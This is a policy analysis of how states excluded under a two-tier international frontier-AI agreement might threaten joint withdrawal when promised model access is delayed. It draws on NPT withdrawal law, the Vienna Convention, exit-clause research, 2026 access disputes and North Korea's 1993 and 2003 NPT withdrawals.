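# Collective withdrawal threats as a penalty for withheld AI access

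## Promised access, two-tier agreements and the option to leave

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier AI systems, the most capable systems at any given time. Many researchers and a growing number of governments want an international agreement to control that work. Such an agreement could let a few states keep frontier systems under supervision, while the others hold back now and share the benefits later.

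Suppose a middle-sized country signs a two-tier agreement in 2027. It caps the size of its data centres, lets inspectors in and drops its plans for a national frontier model. In return, the states that keep frontier systems promise it access to one, with enough computing power to run it, by the end of 2029. The date passes without a model arriving, and the supplying governments say a security review needs more time. The country can wait, complain or threaten to quit the agreement, perhaps together with others in the same position.

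Much of the problem comes from the order in which the promises fall due. The country starts meeting its obligations when it signs, while the suppliers meet theirs years later, when they already have what they wanted. Economists call this a hold-up, where one side commits first and the other then has a reason to reopen the terms. The suppliers also benefit from the delay itself. Their companies face fewer competitors, their armed forces keep a lead, and the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) stay in fewer hands, which lowers the risk of theft. The concern about theft may well be sincere, but a government that wants to keep its monopoly will also ask for more time in the name of safety, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which motive is behind the request.

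A country's position gets worse while it waits for access. Its engineers emigrate or change careers. Newer models also keep coming out, so a model promised in 2027 and delivered in 2031 may be several generations old. Suppliers can therefore technically keep their promise while providing little of value.

The country has few ways to penalize the suppliers for withholding promised access. It has no frontier model of its own to withhold in return. Trade sanctions against a much larger economy tend to hurt the smaller one more, and an international court can hear the case only if the suppliers have accepted its jurisdiction. But the country can withdraw its own compliance, which the suppliers wanted enough to promise access in exchange.

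Suppose suppliers gain G from another year of delay, the delay adds a chance p that members leave, and the suppliers would lose L if those members left. Roughly, delay benefits the suppliers as long as G is greater than p × L. If nobody can imagine a member leaving, p is close to zero and even a small G makes delay worthwhile. A threat to leave raises p. When many states make the threat together, L rises too, since an agreement may survive losing one small country but fail after losing thirty.

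A few terms recur from here on:

- Incumbents are the states that an agreement allows to keep or build frontier AI while others may not. Excluded states are parties that accept the restrictions in return for a promise of access later. An agreement whose rules differ for these two groups is a two-tier regime.
- Safety duties are the obligations that stop anyone building dangerous AI, such as compute limits and inspections.
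- Withheld access means models, computing power or know-how that incumbents promised and then deliver late, in part or not at all.
- An exit threat is a state's statement that it will leave unless it gets something it names. In a joint threat, several states say that they will leave together.
- An outside option is whatever a state can obtain or do once it has left, for instance by turning to a rival supplier or to models that anyone can download. A state with a poor outside option has little to threaten with.

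### Leaving, staying out, cheating and protesting

A state that never signs a treaty may do as much harm as one that leaves, but it has no promise to take back, and nobody had come to rely on its membership. A state that cheats, by secretly building a forbidden data centre while remaining a party, keeps the benefits of membership and is plainly in the wrong if inspectors find the site. Leaving is done openly and is often lawful, because many treaties contain a withdrawal clause, which lets a party leave after a period of notice.

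An unhappy party can also stay and protest. The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of that choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When a firm or organisation gets worse, its customers or members can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it from within, which he called voice. Easy exit weakens voice because the people who care most about quality, and complain the loudest, leave first. His example was the Nigerian railways, which lost their most demanding customers to road haulage and went on performing badly. Yet complaints are also more effective when the listener knows that the speaker could leave. Loyalty matters in his account because it keeps members in the organisation long enough for their complaints to work. A threat to leave is a form of voice that gets its force from the possibility of exit. Hirschman placed the boycott between exit and voice too,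 since customers stop buying in order to change a policy and intend to return. A joint threat to withdraw over withheld access has much the same form, provided that its members would really prefer to stay.

### The nuclear bargain

The best-known two-tier regime is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Under Article II, every other party agrees not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Article IV affirms the right of all parties to peaceful nuclear energy and commits them to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for it. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards an end to the arms race and nuclear disarmament. Inspectors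 can check compliance with Article II by accounting for nuclear material, but the commitments in Articles IV and VI have no quantities or deadlines, and all five nuclear-weapon states still have their weapons.

The NPT is an imperfect parallel for AI because it promised help with reactors and other civilian uses while restricting weapons, whereas an AI agreement might promise access to the same thing it restricts. That would give incumbents a stronger safety argument for withholding access. They could partly address this problem by letting excluded states use a model through a supervised service without handing over the weights, though such a service is also easy to switch off.

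Not all plans for AI treaties divide states in this way. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and found that most would regulate any model whose training uses more than a set amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The suggested limits run from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Some plans add a higher limit, above which only one international laboratory could build models. Tolga Bilge's draft sets this limit at 10²³ FLOP, and one by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil sets it at 10²⁴. The upper tier in these plans is an institution rather than a group of states. But the laboratory would have to be on some state's territory, and somebody would have to decide who may use its models, so a country with little say in those decisions could wait for access just as it would under a two-tier agreement.

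### Where AI stands in December 2026

No state has yet threatened to leave an AI agreement over access, and no treaty that limits frontier AI is in force for a state to leave. Many of the international efforts that Scholefield and colleagues surveyed rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles. The Council of Europe adopted a convention on AI in 2024, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not cap AI models. In the United States, President Trump brought company executives together in September 2026 to sign an agreement that The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes as mainly self-regulation.

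Governments have nevertheless begun to quarrel over access. On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic launched two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Four days later it announced that it was cutting off users' access to both because the US government, citing security, had demanded that foreigners be kept out, according to B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026). G7 leaders met in France that week and discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban, as Rose, Rinke and Payne reported in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). Diplomats said the partners might be countries or companies. The summit ended with a joint promise of closer cooperation on AI. At a closed lunch during the summit, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance to set AI rules, but Constantin (2026),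 in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, found that nothing binding came of it. Washington then lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July, as Stanciuc reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026).

The shutdown lasted less than three weeks and broke no treaty promise, so it was not withheld access as this report uses the term. It is still the best available evidence of how fast one government can close off a frontier model, even to its allies. The allies responded by discussing exemptions, and a scheme with limited places gives each government a reason to seek Washington's favor on its own.

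Access has stayed uncertain since then. A "trusted partner" programme now gives selected companies the most advanced models before the public, but The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* found it poorly understood. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing a Telegraph story, reported that the US government had asked developers not to share unreleased models with Britain's AI Security Institute, a state body that tests them for dangers, and reversed itself in October. Two days after that story, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had still not published its framework for frontier models, which left it unclear whether developers may share them with other foreign governments.

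Access to computing power is subject to the same kind of discretion. On 15 November the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, announced an interim rule meant to stop buyers from evading chip controls by renting machines in third countries (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The rule also adds licence requirements for five more countries, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). A treaty promise of computing power would have to hold despite rules like this one, which an agency can issue with immediate effect.

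China has made the opposite pitch. As the G7 summit ended, China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, said that Beijing was speeding up the creation of a global AI cooperation organisation and invited every country to join. Stan (2026), in *China pitches free AI for the developing world*, reports the invitation alongside China's offer of cheap or free models. At a Shanghai conference in July, Beijing courted developing countries with training and infrastructure. Some guests were wary of early regulation by anyone. Chen (2026), in *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*, quotes a former president of Mongolia, Nambaryn Enkhbayar, who argued that countries must be able to seize the technology's opportunities before governance turns to regulating it.

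Governments raised similar worries at the United Nations meetings in New York in September. *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (Dunya News, 2026) reports that Bangladesh's foreign minister counted 128 delegations that raised AI, up from five delegations four years earlier. Pakistan made the plainest statement about access. Its foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", according to the country-by-country survey *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026). Türkiye's president asked for a UN convention on AI, and Bangladesh's prime minister wanted technology transfer and affordable access. South Africa and the Democratic Republic of Congo both linked AI to their critical minerals, which is about as close as any government in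 the survey came to naming something it could bargain with.

Other speakers sounded as if their countries might never join. India's foreign minister defended each nation's right to develop its own models, Nigeria's vice president refused to surrender the country's technological future to "paranoia", and Argentina's president rejected regulation before harm occurs. To get such governments to give up frontier development, an agreement would have to offer them a lot in return, and they would examine closely whether they could rely on the offer.

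An exit threat also has force only if the incumbent would mind the other side dropping its safety duties, and a government that thinks the danger is imaginary may not mind much. In the comparison above, its L is small. Trump called concerns about AI risk a "hoax", in remarks that Dunya News contrasted with the developing countries' demands. Not every rich country shares that view. In September, Finland and Norway launched a call for testing before release, independent evaluation and consideration of an international institution. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed it, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

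The latest step came on 23 November, when Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states to begin talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists its proposed contents, including common approaches to testing, independent oversight of advanced models and support for countries that lack the means to take part. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he wants the framework ready within a year. It would not be a two-tier regime. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said before the summit that it was neither a treaty nor regulation, and that countries could use it to build up their own safety systems. The organisers had not planned for the summit to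 produce a negotiated outcome.

Participants still discussed access, proposing that governments, businesses and philanthropies give every country a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run AI. On the eve of the summit, a UN scientific panel advised that frontier models are not the only route to AI capacity (Xinhua, *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity*, 2026). Gill observed that many countries cannot test models developed elsewhere. This would matter under any later bargain, because a government that cannot test a model will struggle to show that it received less than it was promised.

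Two leaders at Bridgetown called for conditions on AI sales, which most of the year's statements had lacked. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, argued that AI companies should have to accept a set of security principles before they may sell in a market. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted sales agreements to let buyers shut off a supplier's models in an emergency. Both demands, reported by allAfrica, depend on the seller wanting to keep the customer, and Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, is a small market.

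## What the law allows when promised access does not arrive

If a country leaves an agreement lawfully instead of cheating, the other parties have no breach to punish, and the country's reputation for keeping agreements suffers less. Whether it can leave lawfully when promised access is overdue depends on the treaty's withdrawal clause and, where that is missing or too narrow, on the general law of treaties.

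### The exit clause of the nuclear treaty

Article X.1 of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* is the obvious model for an AI agreement. The official text from UNODA allows a party to withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject matter have jeopardised its "supreme interests". It must give all other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice, including a statement of those events.

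The departing state judges for itself whether its reasons are good enough. Joyner (2012), a specialist in non-proliferation law, reads the clause this way. Evans (2021), in *Going, Going, Gone*, reached the same view because the clause calls withdrawal a right, uses the phrase "if it decides" and sets up nobody to review the decision. Evans found only one legal limit, the general duty of good faith, which requires the stated reasons to be sincere. The United States told the other parties in 2007 that the treaty contains no power to stop a withdrawal, even if the reasons are frivolous.

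A state could therefore leave over late access, and no court or committee could stop it. But it would have to publish its reasons, and other governments would consider those reasons when deciding how to treat it. Some phrases in the clause fit a complaint about access better than others.

Late delivery is common in international projects, so a delay of a few months would be weak grounds for claiming an "extraordinary event". An open refusal, or a third postponement with no new date, would be stronger grounds. The state would not need to show that the delay was unforeseeable. Evans rejects that requirement because many governments suggested during the NPT talks that the nuclear powers' failure to disarm might justify leaving, and that failure was foreseeable.

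Whether withheld access relates to the treaty's "subject matter" would depend on where the promise of access is written. Under the NPT, a refusal to share reactor technology clearly qualifies, since Article IV covers such sharing. Incumbents in an AI agreement might prefer to put the safety duties in the treaty and leave access to a political declaration or to contracts with companies. A state that withdrew over a broken contract would find it harder to tie the breach to the treaty's subject matter.

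"Supreme interests" is the hardest phrase to meet. Evans cites two lawyers, den Dekker and Coppen, who assume that in treaties on weapons of mass destruction it refers to a state's security. On that reading, lost economic growth would not count. The country would do better to make a defence argument, for instance that attackers are using frontier models against its banks and power grid while its own defenders have none. It would also need to show damage that has already happened. Nielsen and Simpson (2004), in *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History*, record that Brazil wanted the clause to cover circumstances that "may affect" supreme interests, and that Nigeria wanted to include developments "likely to jeopardize" merely national ones. But the final text refers to events that "have jeopardized" supreme interests, which fits poorly with a forecast that the country will fall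 behind.

The three-month notice period came from the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. It gives the other parties time to change the departing state's mind or prepare for its absence. Three months is long enough for an incumbent to provide access to a hosted model it was merely reluctant to share, but hardly long enough to build a data centre. Notice may not be a strict condition of withdrawal. Evans follows Asada and Kirgis in treating it as a promise, so a state that left early would owe some form of reparation but would no longer be a party. North Korea, by its own count, gave one day's notice in 2003.

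The 1963 treaty did not require a withdrawing state to give reasons or notify the Security Council. The NPT's drafters added both requirements, over some objections. Romania thought the reasons were the departing government's own business, and Brazil complained that the Council could include states outside the treaty. Mohamed Shaker, the Egyptian diplomat who wrote the standard history of the talks, described the additions as a further check on hasty withdrawal that left the basic right intact.

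Lawyers disagree about what the Council may do with the statement. Nielsen and Simpson conclude that it can review and judge the reasons but cannot veto the withdrawal. Evans finds no such reviewing role in the treaty. The Council's real power comes from the UN Charter, which lets it impose sanctions when it sees a threat to international peace, and *Right to Withdraw from the NPT* argues that the right to leave is therefore not unconditional. If an AI agreement copied the procedure, a complaint about access would go to a body where the United States and China both have a veto. Either could block action against itself for withholding a model, or against a departing state that it wanted as a friend.

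### The clause as pressure on the nuclear powers

Some governments at the NPT talks wanted the exit clause partly because they saw it as an effective way to press the nuclear powers to disarm, according to a 2014 study by Coppen. *When is it legitimate to abandon the NPT* (Pretorius and Sauer, 2022) reports this finding. In a passage it quotes, even the United States acknowledged the concern of states without nuclear weapons, which believed that such an important treaty should be open to termination if its wider purposes, including disarmament, were not being met.

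The drafting history of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives some support to treating unkept promises as grounds for withdrawal. Burma wanted the withdrawal clause to say that a party could leave if others failed to honour the disarmament article, and Nigeria wanted to let a party withdraw if "the aims of the Treaty are being frustrated". Italy and West Germany disliked giving up nuclear weapons indefinitely while others made no promise to disarm, and Nielsen and Simpson describe the clause as partly a concession to them.

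Yet the final clause does not name disarmament as a ground for withdrawal. New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT* explains that the American and Soviet drafters refused to make non-proliferation and disarmament conditional on each other because they feared the link would block progress on both. This is compatible with Coppen's finding. A party may leave because the nuclear powers have kept their weapons, but while it stays it must keep its own promise whatever they do. However, Coppen's evidence concerns disarmament, which is less like access to AI than Article IV's promise of nuclear technology is.

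### Leaving under the general law of treaties

A state denied the access it was promised might find that the AI agreement has no withdrawal clause, or one whose conditions it cannot meet. It would then turn to the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (FCDO, 1980). The United States has never ratified the Convention but accepts much of it as customary law.

Article 54 allows a party to leave as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 presumes that no party may leave. A state can overcome that presumption by showing that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and it must then give at least twelve months' notice. During the NPT talks, the Soviet Union argued that every state has a sovereign right to quit, so an exit clause was unnecessary. Excluded states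 would be unwise to rely on that view, because incumbents would reply that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe is by nature meant to last.

Article 60 deals with material breach, which means repudiating a treaty or violating a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose of the treaty". If a treaty has only two parties, the injured one may then end it. If it has many, ending it takes the unanimous agreement of all the parties except the offender, and that would include any other incumbents. An injured state acting alone can only suspend the treaty, and it has two ways of doing so:

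- A party that the breach has "specially affected" may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. This is of little use for safety duties, because a country cannot exceed its limit on data centres towards one state while respecting it towards the rest.
- Any party may suspend the treaty for itself if the breach radically changes every party's position. A forbidden training run by an incumbent could have that effect. A model that reaches one country two years late probably could not. Excluded states would have a better case if the incumbents had withheld access from all of them.

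Suspension under Article 60 is also slow. The state must notify the others in writing and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months for objections. If anyone objects, the parties must seek a settlement, and one of them can start formal conciliation only after another twelve months. More than a year after its notice, the country could still be arguing about whether a breach had occurred. Waiting quietly is also risky, because under Article 45 a state that accepts a situation by its conduct can lose the right to complain of the breach. A government should therefore at least protest in writing each time it lets a deadline pass.

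Article 62 covers a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the duties they still have to perform. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected a plea of this kind from Hungary in its dispute with Slovakia over dams on the Danube. A plea based on late access would probably fail too, because delay is foreseeable and the country's own duties are unchanged, with its data centres subject to the same limit as before. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests a more promising case, in which a state outside the agreement gains a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have.

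Once a state has withdrawn, Article 70 frees it from further performance unless the treaty provides otherwise. Rights and obligations already created by carrying out the treaty survive. A country that had received a model's weights could argue that it may keep them, and it could still claim compensation for deliveries that were overdue when it left. It would have no claim to anything due later, and a supplier could cut off a hosted service on the day the withdrawal took effect. A state also cannot normally drop its safety duties and keep its access, because under Article 44 withdrawal applies to the whole treaty.

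Under Article 68, a state can revoke its notice of withdrawal at any time before it takes effect. A state that would rather bargain than leave can therefore give notice, wait for the model to arrive, and then revoke the notice and stay.

The country could also stay in the treaty and demand reparation under the law of state responsibility, which governs what a state owes after breaking an international obligation. In a second essay on leaving the NPT, Joyner (2012) agreed with the lawyer Matthew Happold that these rules apply to non-proliferation treaties in theory but matter little in practice.

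### Why a vague promise is hard to enforce

To establish a material breach, the excluded state has to show what the incumbent owed, that the incumbent failed to deliver it, and that the provision was essential to the treaty. The NPT's promises make each of these hard to prove. Article IV calls for contributions to its "fullest possible exchange" only from parties "in a position to do so", so a supplier that has shipped nothing for five years can argue that nothing more was possible.

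Article V of the NPT more closely resembles a promise of AI access. It offered states without nuclear weapons the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers hoped to use for digging canals and harbours. It ruled out discrimination and required the price to be as low as possible and exclude research and development costs. But it specified no quantity, and its only timetable was that talks should start "as soon as possible". The service was never set up. Few governments minded, because the technology had lost its appeal, but a government that did mind could not have pointed to a missed deadline.

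Disagreement over Article VI has lasted much longer. Pretorius and Sauer explain that the nuclear powers can read it as a promise to negotiate, while most other parties read it as a promise to disarm. *The Cases against the Nuclear Weapons States* (Roscini, 2015) describes how the Marshall Islands tried to settle the matter in April 2014 by filing cases against all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice. The court listed only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan, which had accepted its compulsory jurisdiction. In 2016 it dismissed those three because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them, so it never ruled on what Article VI requires.

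Whether a provision is "essential" depends on the treaty's purpose, and lawyers still disagree about the purpose of the NPT. Joyner gives little weight to its title, which mentions only non-proliferation. A critique of his work from the Arms Control Association, an American research group, argues that the title may be the best evidence of the treaty's main purpose. If so, the promises of technology and disarmament look secondary, and breaking them is less likely to count as a material breach. The same argument would arise over an AI agreement whose title and preamble mentioned only safety.

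The agreement could instead oblige each incumbent to provide, by 31 December 2029, hosted access to a model no more than a year older than its best one, with a fixed number of chip-hours a month. An outside body could check on 1 January 2030 whether each incumbent had done so. An incumbent that had not could no longer claim that it was doing its best, though it might plead a security exception if the treaty contained one. The country would still have to show that the access provision was essential, which would be much easier if the treaty said so. A measurable promise would also strengthen a withdrawal under a clause like Article X.1, because the statement of reasons could cite a documented failure.

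### Why weak states ask for exit clauses

Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans argue in *Insuring the weak* that an exit clause works as insurance for weak states, even though strong states can leave more easily. A weak state that joins an international organisation risks being outvoted later by a core of powerful members who change the organisation's policies in their own favour. If it has no veto, it can at least ask for an easy way out before it signs.

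The argument rests on a simple game. Membership is initially worth b to the weak states, and the core can push through a change that gains it x and leaves them x worse off. If the weak states have no right to leave, quitting brings them a loss of w from legal trouble and damaged reputation. They will accept any x that leaves them no worse off than quitting, so the core can take as much as b + w. The core can take at most b if they have a free right to exit, and nothing if they have a veto.

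If b is 10 and w is 4, the weak states end up with –4 if they have neither an exit right nor a veto, 0 with an exit right and 10 with a veto. They would refuse to join without either protection, and the core prefers giving them an exit right to giving them a veto. The game models policy changes rather than broken promises, but withheld access has a similar effect because it moves value from excluded states to incumbents after everybody has joined. A free exit keeps the weak states from ending up worse off than if they had never joined, but it does not secure the benefits that persuaded them to join.

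To test the argument, Daßler and colleagues compared voting rules with exit clauses in 264 organisations founded since the Second World War. Of the 94 that decided unanimously, 39 (41%) had an exit clause when they were founded. The share was 57% among the 122 with majority voting and 77% among the 48 with weighted voting, where powerful members usually have more votes. In their fullest model, which covers 171 organisations and allows for size, subject and differences in power, the estimated probability of an exit clause was 40% with unanimity and almost 70% without it, rising above 90% where members were also very unequal in power.

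Daßler and colleagues do not claim that voting rules cause exit clauses, since founders choose both together. The figures also cannot show who asked for the clause, although some cases fit, such as the eastern European countries that demanded an exit right as the European Union prepared to admit them.

The theory predicts that the core will offer neither a veto nor an exit right if leaving brings a large gain at the expense of those who stay. An agreement to restrain AI could easily create that temptation, because a state that left could build what the others had given up. But the data do not support the prediction. The researchers used enforcement powers as a sign of the temptation to leave, and organisations with these powers were not clearly more or less likely to have an exit clause. The NPT has an exit clause despite the same temptation.

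### Exit clauses in AI texts

The drafts and treaties on AI differ considerably in how they let a state withdraw. The table compares them with the Vienna Convention's default rule, the NPT and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, a 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to limit missile defences.

| Text | Notice period | What else the departing state faces |
|---|---|---|
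| NPT, Article X.1 | 3 months | Must state its reasons to all parties and the Security Council |
| ABM Treaty | 6 months | Must state its reasons to the other parties |
| Vienna Convention, Article 56 | 12 months | Must show that the parties intended, or the treaty implies, a right to leave |
| Council of Europe AI convention | About 3 months | Needs no reasons |
| Finke's proposal | 4 months | May leave only in extraordinary circumstances |
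| Draft by Scher and colleagues | 12 months | Must be certified as unable to build forbidden AI; remains open to enforcement |

A party can easily leave the Council of Europe's AI convention by notifying the organisation's Secretary General. The withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed. Easy exit suits this treaty because it sets no limits on AI models, so leaving it does not free any dangerous technology from restrictions.

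Finke arrived at a four-month notice period by imagining a state outside the agreement that obtains enough chips to match the leading members and begins building a data centre. The members would need to be free to respond before construction finished, and the fastest a frontier data centre has been built so far is about four months. That period is at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied, so most of those treaties make a departing state wait longer. Finke chose it for leading states that need to keep ahead of an outsider. In a dispute over access, it would give incumbents a tight but workable deadline for opening a hosted model, and it would give inspectors little time before they lost their right of entry.

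The strictest exit terms are in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group. It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and put the United States and China in charge as the first members of an executive council. Other states could receive benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Under Article XV, a state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice, during which the others seek to certify that it will be unable to build the forbidden systems. After leaving, it remains exposed to enforcement, which ranges from sanctions to disrupting the development of superintelligence.

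Such terms make sense if one departure could endanger everyone, but they also take away most of the leverage that leaving could give a state when access is withheld. The state would lose its claim to future access and still be unable to build its own frontier model, so incumbents would have less to fear from its departure. They would still lose a willing partner in inspections, and other states might follow. By the reasoning of Daßler and colleagues, smaller states have the most cause to want an easier exit, since they would start without a seat on the council. They would have to ask for easier exit terms before joining, while the coalition still needed their signatures.

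## North Korea and Iran: what threats to leave the NPT gained and cost

North Korea is the only state that has given notice under the NPT's withdrawal clause, first in 1993 and again in 2003. The United States offered it two power reactors and half a million tons of oil a year after the first notice. After the second, North Korea built a nuclear arsenal and came under some of the heaviest sanctions in UN history. Iran has repeatedly threatened to leave since Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in 2025, but it had not given notice by late November 2026.

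### The inspection dispute and the notice of March 1993

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 under pressure from the Soviet Union, which had offered to build it nuclear power stations but never delivered them. The treaty required North Korea to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. North Korea should have had an inspection agreement in force within 18 months, but it did not sign one until January 1992.

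That May North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, a bomb material, in a single experiment in 1990. A bomb takes several kilograms. Inspectors checked the claim using samples from the nuclear complex at Yongbyon. Separated plutonium slowly produces americium, so the share of americium in a sample shows when the plutonium was separated. The samples pointed to several rounds of separation over about three years, which meant that the country might hold more plutonium than it had declared.

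The IAEA asked to see two sites it suspected of holding waste from this work. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites. On 25 February 1993 the agency's board demanded access within a month. On 12 March North Korea gave three months' notice that it was leaving the treaty. It cited the joint military exercise that the United States and South Korea had just resumed, and the agency's demand, which it blamed on American influence.

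The board reported North Korea to the Security Council on 1 April. The same day, the United States, Britain and Russia, which keep the treaty's official records, questioned whether North Korea's stated reasons for withdrawing were extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject matter. The Council adopted Resolution 825 on 11 May by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining. The resolution called on North Korea to reconsider and honour its obligations, but threatened no penalty.

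American and North Korean diplomats began talks in New York on 2 June and issued a joint statement on 11 June, one day before the notice ran out. The two governments agreed on principles that included assurances against the threat and use of force, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal for "as long as it considers necessary".

North Korea gave up little for this and could still threaten to leave. The law of treaties allows a state to revoke its notice of withdrawal but has no provision for pausing it. North Korea claimed that its notice period had been paused with one day left and that it had a special status, under which it need not accept full inspections. If that was right, it could leave the treaty with a day's warning.

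### What North Korea won in 1994

The June statement did not mention reactors. A month later in Geneva, North Korea offered to replace its graphite-moderated reactors, which are well suited to making bomb-grade plutonium, with light-water reactors, which are less suited to it. The United States said it was prepared to support the idea, but the talks then stalled over inspections.

In May 1994 North Korea began unloading about 8,000 spent fuel rods from its working reactor, in a way that destroyed the evidence inspectors needed to reconstruct its past plutonium production. The rods held enough plutonium for about five bombs. The United States sought UN sanctions, and the Pentagon drew up plans for a strike on Yongbyon. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June and came back with an offer from North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, to freeze the country's nuclear programme. The United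 States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994.

| Promise | Terms in the Agreed Framework | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Light-water reactors for North Korea | About 2,000 megawatts in total, by a target date of 2003 | The suppliers gave up in 2006, with about a third of the work done |
| Heavy fuel oil for North Korea | 500,000 tons a year until the first reactor was running | Deliveries continued, often late, until late 2002 |
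| Freeze on North Korea's own reactors and plutonium plant | Within one month, under IAEA monitoring | The freeze held for eight years |
| Full IAEA inspections | Before key nuclear components arrived | Never took place |
| Dismantling of the frozen plants | By the time the new reactors were complete | Never took place |

North Korea also agreed to remain a party to the NPT. In effect, the United States had made concessions to regain a commitment that North Korea had already made in 1985.

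American negotiators had several reasons to offer so much. If North Korea had left the treaty, it could have turned its spent fuel into bombs within months. The timing also strengthened North Korea's position, because the NPT's parties would meet in the spring of 1995, at the end of the treaty's first 25 years, to decide how long to extend it. The United States wanted an indefinite extension, and a member leaving to build nuclear weapons would have weakened the case for one.

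It is hard to say how much of the deal North Korea owed to its exit threat. The notice brought the United States into direct talks, which it had largely avoided until then. But the offer of reactors became firm only after North Korea had unloaded the fuel, a step it could have taken without mentioning Article X. The tactic was also very dangerous. By June 1994 the Clinton administration was considering reinforcements for South Korea and thought that sanctions might lead to war. Former president Jimmy Carter's visit to Pyongyang that month eased the crisis, but a government that copied North Korea's moves could not count on a similar intervention.

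The Agreed Framework protected North Korea from exploitation in a way that an AI agreement might not protect its members. North Korea had to freeze its plants at once, but it could keep them until the new reactors were complete, and the spent fuel stayed in the country under seal. If the Americans failed to deliver, North Korea could break the seals and resume where it had stopped. A country that gives up its national AI programme has no comparable fallback, because its chips and skills go out of date.

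### The reactors that never came

The promise of reactors was weaker than it looked. The year 2003 was only a "target date" for providing them. President Clinton promised in a letter to use the full powers of his office to get the reactors built, and to have the United States provide them if the project failed for reasons beyond North Korea's control. The second promise needed approval from Congress, and within three weeks Republicans, many of whom disliked the deal, won control of Congress.

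In March 1995 the United States, South Korea and Japan set up the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) to build the reactors. South Korea agreed to pay about 70% of the estimated $4.6 billion cost, which gave a country technically still at war with North Korea a large say in the schedule. The parties argued about whether to call the reactors South Korean. In 1996 a North Korean submarine ran aground on the South's coast and landed armed men, and work stopped until the North expressed regret. KEDO broke ground in August 1997. Japan suspended its cooperation for a time after North Korea fired a long-range rocket over it in 1998. KEDO poured the first concrete for a reactor building in August 2002, when the first plant should have been nearly ready.

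These years most resemble withheld AI access. North Korea had stopped its own programme and was waiting for technology that others had promised. It complained, asked for compensation for the electricity it had lost, and warned that it might restart its reactors, but none of this brought the project back on schedule. North Korea could not speed up a late delivery even with a mothballed plutonium plant, so excluded states with much less to restart are unlikely to find it easy. The comparison is imperfect because North Korea caused some of the delay itself.

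North Korea was also breaking its side of the bargain. In October 2002 the American envoy James Kelly confronted officials in Pyongyang with intelligence that their country was secretly acquiring equipment to enrich uranium, the other main route to a bomb. The Americans said the officials had admitted it, but North Korea denied that they had. In 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a working enrichment plant.

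On 14 November 2002, KEDO's board decided that the oil shipments would stop in December. On 12 December, North Korea announced that it would restart its reactor. It then removed the IAEA's seals and cameras and expelled the inspectors, who left on 31 December. KEDO suspended construction a year later and ended the project on 31 May 2006, after spending about $1.5 billion.

### The notice of January 2003

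On 10 January 2003 North Korea declared that its withdrawal from the NPT had "automatic and immediate" effect. It had suspended its earlier notice of withdrawal in 1993 after 89 days, and it argued that it had to give the other parties only one more day. By this count it left the treaty on 11 January. It also said that it did not intend to make nuclear weapons and would use its reactors only to generate electricity.

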